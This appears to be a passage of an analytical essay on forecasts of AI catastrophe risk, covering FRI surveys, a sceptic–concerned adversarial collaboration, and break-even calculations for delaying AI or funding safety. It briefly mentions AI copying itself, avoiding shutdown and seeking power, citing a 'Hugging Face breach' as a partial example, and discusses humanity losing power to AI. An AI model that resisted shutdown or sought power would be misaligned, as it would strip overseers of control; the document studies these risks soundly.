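| Experts, 2026 panel, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

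The overall figures for 2026 come from Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. The figures for the slow and rapid scenarios come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

Superforecasters' estimate for 2030 was ten times higher in 2026 than in 2022, although less time remained for a catastrophe to happen. Their estimate for the whole century hardly changed. The experts' estimate fell from 12% to 5%, but this is weaker evidence because FRI recruited the two groups separately and the panel was not a repeat of the tournament. The panel finished on 10 June, a month before the breach.

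Experts give much higher odds when the cut-off for catastrophe is much lower. The same panel put a 62% chance on AI causing an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025, revising their answers after reading one another's reasoning. For 18 of the risks, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10%, but a catastrophe in that study could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A million deaths is about one eight-hundredth of FRI's cut-off, and unemployment could cause the financial loss without killing anybody.

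One small survey was done after the summer of 2026. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in early October, and just over four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. That share is no higher than AI Impacts found in 2024, but support for slowing development looks higher. About 40% wanted to slow the most powerful models and another 16% wanted a temporary halt, whereas in AI Impacts' survey 34% preferred slower development, 34% faster and 29% the current speed. With 103 people the margin of error is about ten percentage points, and the two surveys asked different questions, so this is only a hint that the breach changed researchers' views on pace more than their estimates of the risk.

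### What a probability means when nothing can be counted

A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% is stating how confident she is that it will happen. She thinks it is about as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of twenty. The number is useful for comparing this risk with others and for checking whether her views are consistent with each other. The answers about loss of control were inconsistent.

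Forecasters can test their probability estimates by checking many of them together. If someone gives a 10% chance to each of 200 events, about 20 should happen. Superforecasters earned their name by doing well on questions that resolved within a few years, and nobody knows how well their skill carries over to forecasts about 2100. Forecasts of human extinction can't be tested this way, because nobody would be alive to record the result if it happened.

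Grace notes that her surveys disprove the old claim that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction. She calls the answers rough estimates, better as a reason for more careful study than as numbers to act on. But she also points out that a government deciding whether to speed up or regulate a technology is relying on some guess about the harm, even if nobody writes it down. This is a good reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to keep such estimates out of policy.

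### An attempt to settle the disagreement

After the 2022 tournament, in which neither side persuaded the other much, FRI tried again with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023. The 11 "concerned" participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. Both groups read background material, argued online and in video calls, and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds.

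| Median estimate | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| More than 60% of people die within a five-year period before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
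| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

FRI chose the participants because they disagreed, so 20% and 0.12% don't represent the views of any wider population. It also defined existential catastrophe very narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million or its yearly output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. This excluded a future in which humanity was large and well fed but had lost all its power to AI. When the question changed to the death of 60% of people, the sceptics' median rose about tenfold.

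Argument accounted for little of even this small change. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to focus on AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

The researchers tested several explanations for the gap. Misunderstanding explained little, because each group could summarise the other's case well. Lack of effort didn't explain much either, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

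Different expectations about the next few years also explained surprisingly little of the disagreement. The most useful question was whether METR or a similar group would report by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

That figure is small partly because a person's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by their chances. If she expected to end up higher, she should already have raised her estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and thinks some warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing. She would move to 3.37% if it appeared and to 0.41% if it did not, and 0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% is about 1%. She must therefore think a sign that would greatly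 alarm her is unlikely, and the answer to a single question would seldom, on average, bring together two people who disagree strongly.

The groups disagreed about the longer term. Their expectations of powerful AI by 2100 and of severe harm over a thousand years were nearly the same, but the concerned group put most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. The sceptics thought AI would take longer to far exceed human abilities in every field and would less often develop goals that lead to extinction. They also thought killing every human would remain difficult even for an advanced system, and that society would respond better to the danger.

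Different starting assumptions lay behind these disagreements. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones when they arrived, and they trusted arguments with many steps more than the sceptics did. In replies to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, readers disagreed about what this meant. One thought that anybody who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, whatever their temperament. Another answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records strongly suggests it is weak.

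The second reader has a point, but the forecasters earned their records in a world that mostly did change slowly, and the dispute is about whether it will continue to do so. Evidence may do more to resolve this than further debate. The sceptics said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities and harmful power-seeking, and the Hugging Face breach is at least a partial example of both. FRI could learn a good deal by asking the same 22 people the same questions again.

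### A break-even calculation

The odds alone don't determine a policy. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in another round of FRI's panel, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. Someone who expects AI to do good can still want to wait, if waiting reduces the chance of disaster enough to outweigh the downsides of waiting.

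About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.73%. Suppose that AI would end all such deaths as soon as it arrived, that a catastrophe would kill everyone, and that only people now alive count. Then 0.73% of them would die during a one-year delay, so the delay would reduce expected deaths if it cut the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

More exactly, let m be the share of people who die in a year, p the risk without a delay, and r the amount by which a one-year delay reduces that risk. Without the delay, a share 1 − p of people survive. With the delay, the share is (1 − m)(1 − p + r). The delay saves more people if r > m(1 − p)/(1 − m).

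| Risk without a delay | Reduction needed from a year's delay | As a share of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 0.74 points | Impossible |
| 1% | 0.73 points | 73% |
| 5% | 0.70 points | 14% |
| 10% | 0.66 points | 7% |
| 20% | 0.59 points | 3% |

On these assumptions, the median sceptic in FRI's project should oppose a one-year delay even if it removed the whole risk, while the median concerned participant should accept one that removed a thirtieth of it. The disagreement over odds therefore matters a great deal, but the assumptions strongly favour going ahead. They even make never building AI the worst choice, since everyone now alive would eventually die.

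Delay is easier to justify under more realistic assumptions about AI's benefits. Suppose AI added ten years to each life instead of ending death. A person who died during the delay would lose those ten years, while a person killed in a catastrophe would lose those ten years and perhaps 40 ordinary years as well. The break-even point therefore falls to about 0.15 points.

A long wait for AI's benefits does little to change the threshold. If cures took 20 years to arrive and a year's delay in AI pushed each one back a year, the delay would still cause roughly a year's worth of deaths, only later. The threshold falls if something else is holding up the cures. If hospitals had so little room for trials that a year's delay in AI set cures back by only three months, the threshold would be about 0.18 points.

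Counting future people changes the answer most. A year's delay still means 60 million deaths, but extinction also prevents everyone who would have been born later. With ten future people for each person now alive, the threshold drops to about 0.07 points, and with a thousand it is less than a thousandth of a point. Some people think those who never exist lose nothing, and for them the original threshold stands. Surveys of AI researchers can't resolve this disagreement because it is about ethics.

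### How much risk is wealth worth?

AI might also make people much richer. Let v be the value of a year of life at today's living standard and g the value that the new wealth adds to each year. If the alternative is never to build AI, the gamble is worth taking only when (1 − p)(v + g) > v, which means the risk p must be below g/(v + g).

The size of g depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as people consume more. A second home, for example, usually adds less to someone's life than the first. In the table, a year of life is worth five times a year's present consumption, a figure chosen only for illustration.

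| Value of an extra pound after income doubles | Tolerable risk if AI makes people ten times richer | If it makes them limitlessly rich |
|---|---|---|
| The same as before | 64% | Up to 100% |
| Half | 32% | Up to 100% |
| A quarter | 15% | 17% |
| An eighth | 9% | 9% |

In the lower rows, even unlimited wealth can't justify a large risk, because people need to be alive to enjoy it and soon have most of what they want. Longer life can justify a larger risk because the gain and the possible loss are both years of life. If AI doubled everyone's remaining years, a risk of up to 50% would be tolerable, however little people cared about money. The medical benefits that Amodei describes are therefore a much better argument for taking risks than economic growth is.

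None of this makes a 10% risk acceptable when a delay could reduce it to 5%. The table compares building AI with never building it, but a third option is to build it more slowly.

Similar arithmetic applies to spending on safety. Suppose a government would pay $1 million to prevent one death. A programme costing $205 billion, about what Alphabet expects to spend in 2026, would be worth its cost if it prevented 205,000 expected deaths. In a world of 8.2 billion people, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.0025 percentage points would do that. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.12% should therefore still favour the programme if it removed about a fiftieth of that risk. This makes safety research easier to agree on than delay, and 72% of the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey wanted more of it.

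### False precision and the case for precaution

These calculations look more exact than they are. The quantity that matters most is r, how much a given delay or programme would lower the risk, but respondents to the surveys described above estimated only the total risk. A delay might even raise the risk if it let a careless rival take the lead.

FRI's slow and rapid scenarios come closest to an estimate of r. The median expert puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one, a difference of eight percentage points. A catastrophe at FRI's cut-off would kill 820 million people, so the difference is about 66 million expected deaths, or roughly one year of deaths from all causes. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the difference would be about 656 million expected deaths, or 11 years of deaths from all causes. The same forecasts could therefore justify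 going without a technology that ends death for one year or for 11, depending on how many people the catastrophe would kill. They also don't show what a deliberate slowdown would achieve, because AI might progress slowly just because it is hard to build, and the risk could then differ from the risk if governments held it back.

A precautionary rule needs fewer numbers. It sets a ceiling on the chance of irreversible disaster, and anyone who wants to go ahead must show that the risk is below it, whatever the benefits. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that many risk-management frameworks call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". Scher and colleagues' proposal for an international halt follows the same logic with a much stricter standard.

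Such a rule can produce agreement where weighing costs and benefits does not. If the ceiling were one in a thousand, both of FRI's groups would judge AI too dangerous at present, although their estimates differ by a factor of more than 150. One of the sceptics wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying calls for the same response as a 25% chance, because both are "too damn high".

But somebody has to choose the ceiling, and showing that the risk is below it takes the same kind of estimate that people distrust. The rule can also overlook the danger of doing without AI. In the slow scenario, FRI's median expert attributed about 30% of all global catastrophic risk to AI, which leaves most of it to causes such as war and disease. Better AI might reduce some of those risks. If every option exceeds the ceiling, the rule can't choose between them, and people still have to compare the odds.

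Precaution is most persuasive for short delays with a definite purpose. Training that Anthropic put off in November can still start in January, but nobody can reverse an extinction. People who die during a delay can't be brought back either, so anyone who proposes one should say what they expect to learn or fix in that time. Even if AI would end all death, a six-week delay would lead to the deaths of at most about 0.08% of the people now alive. Lowering the risk of extinction by about 0.08 percentage points would save as many lives in expectation.
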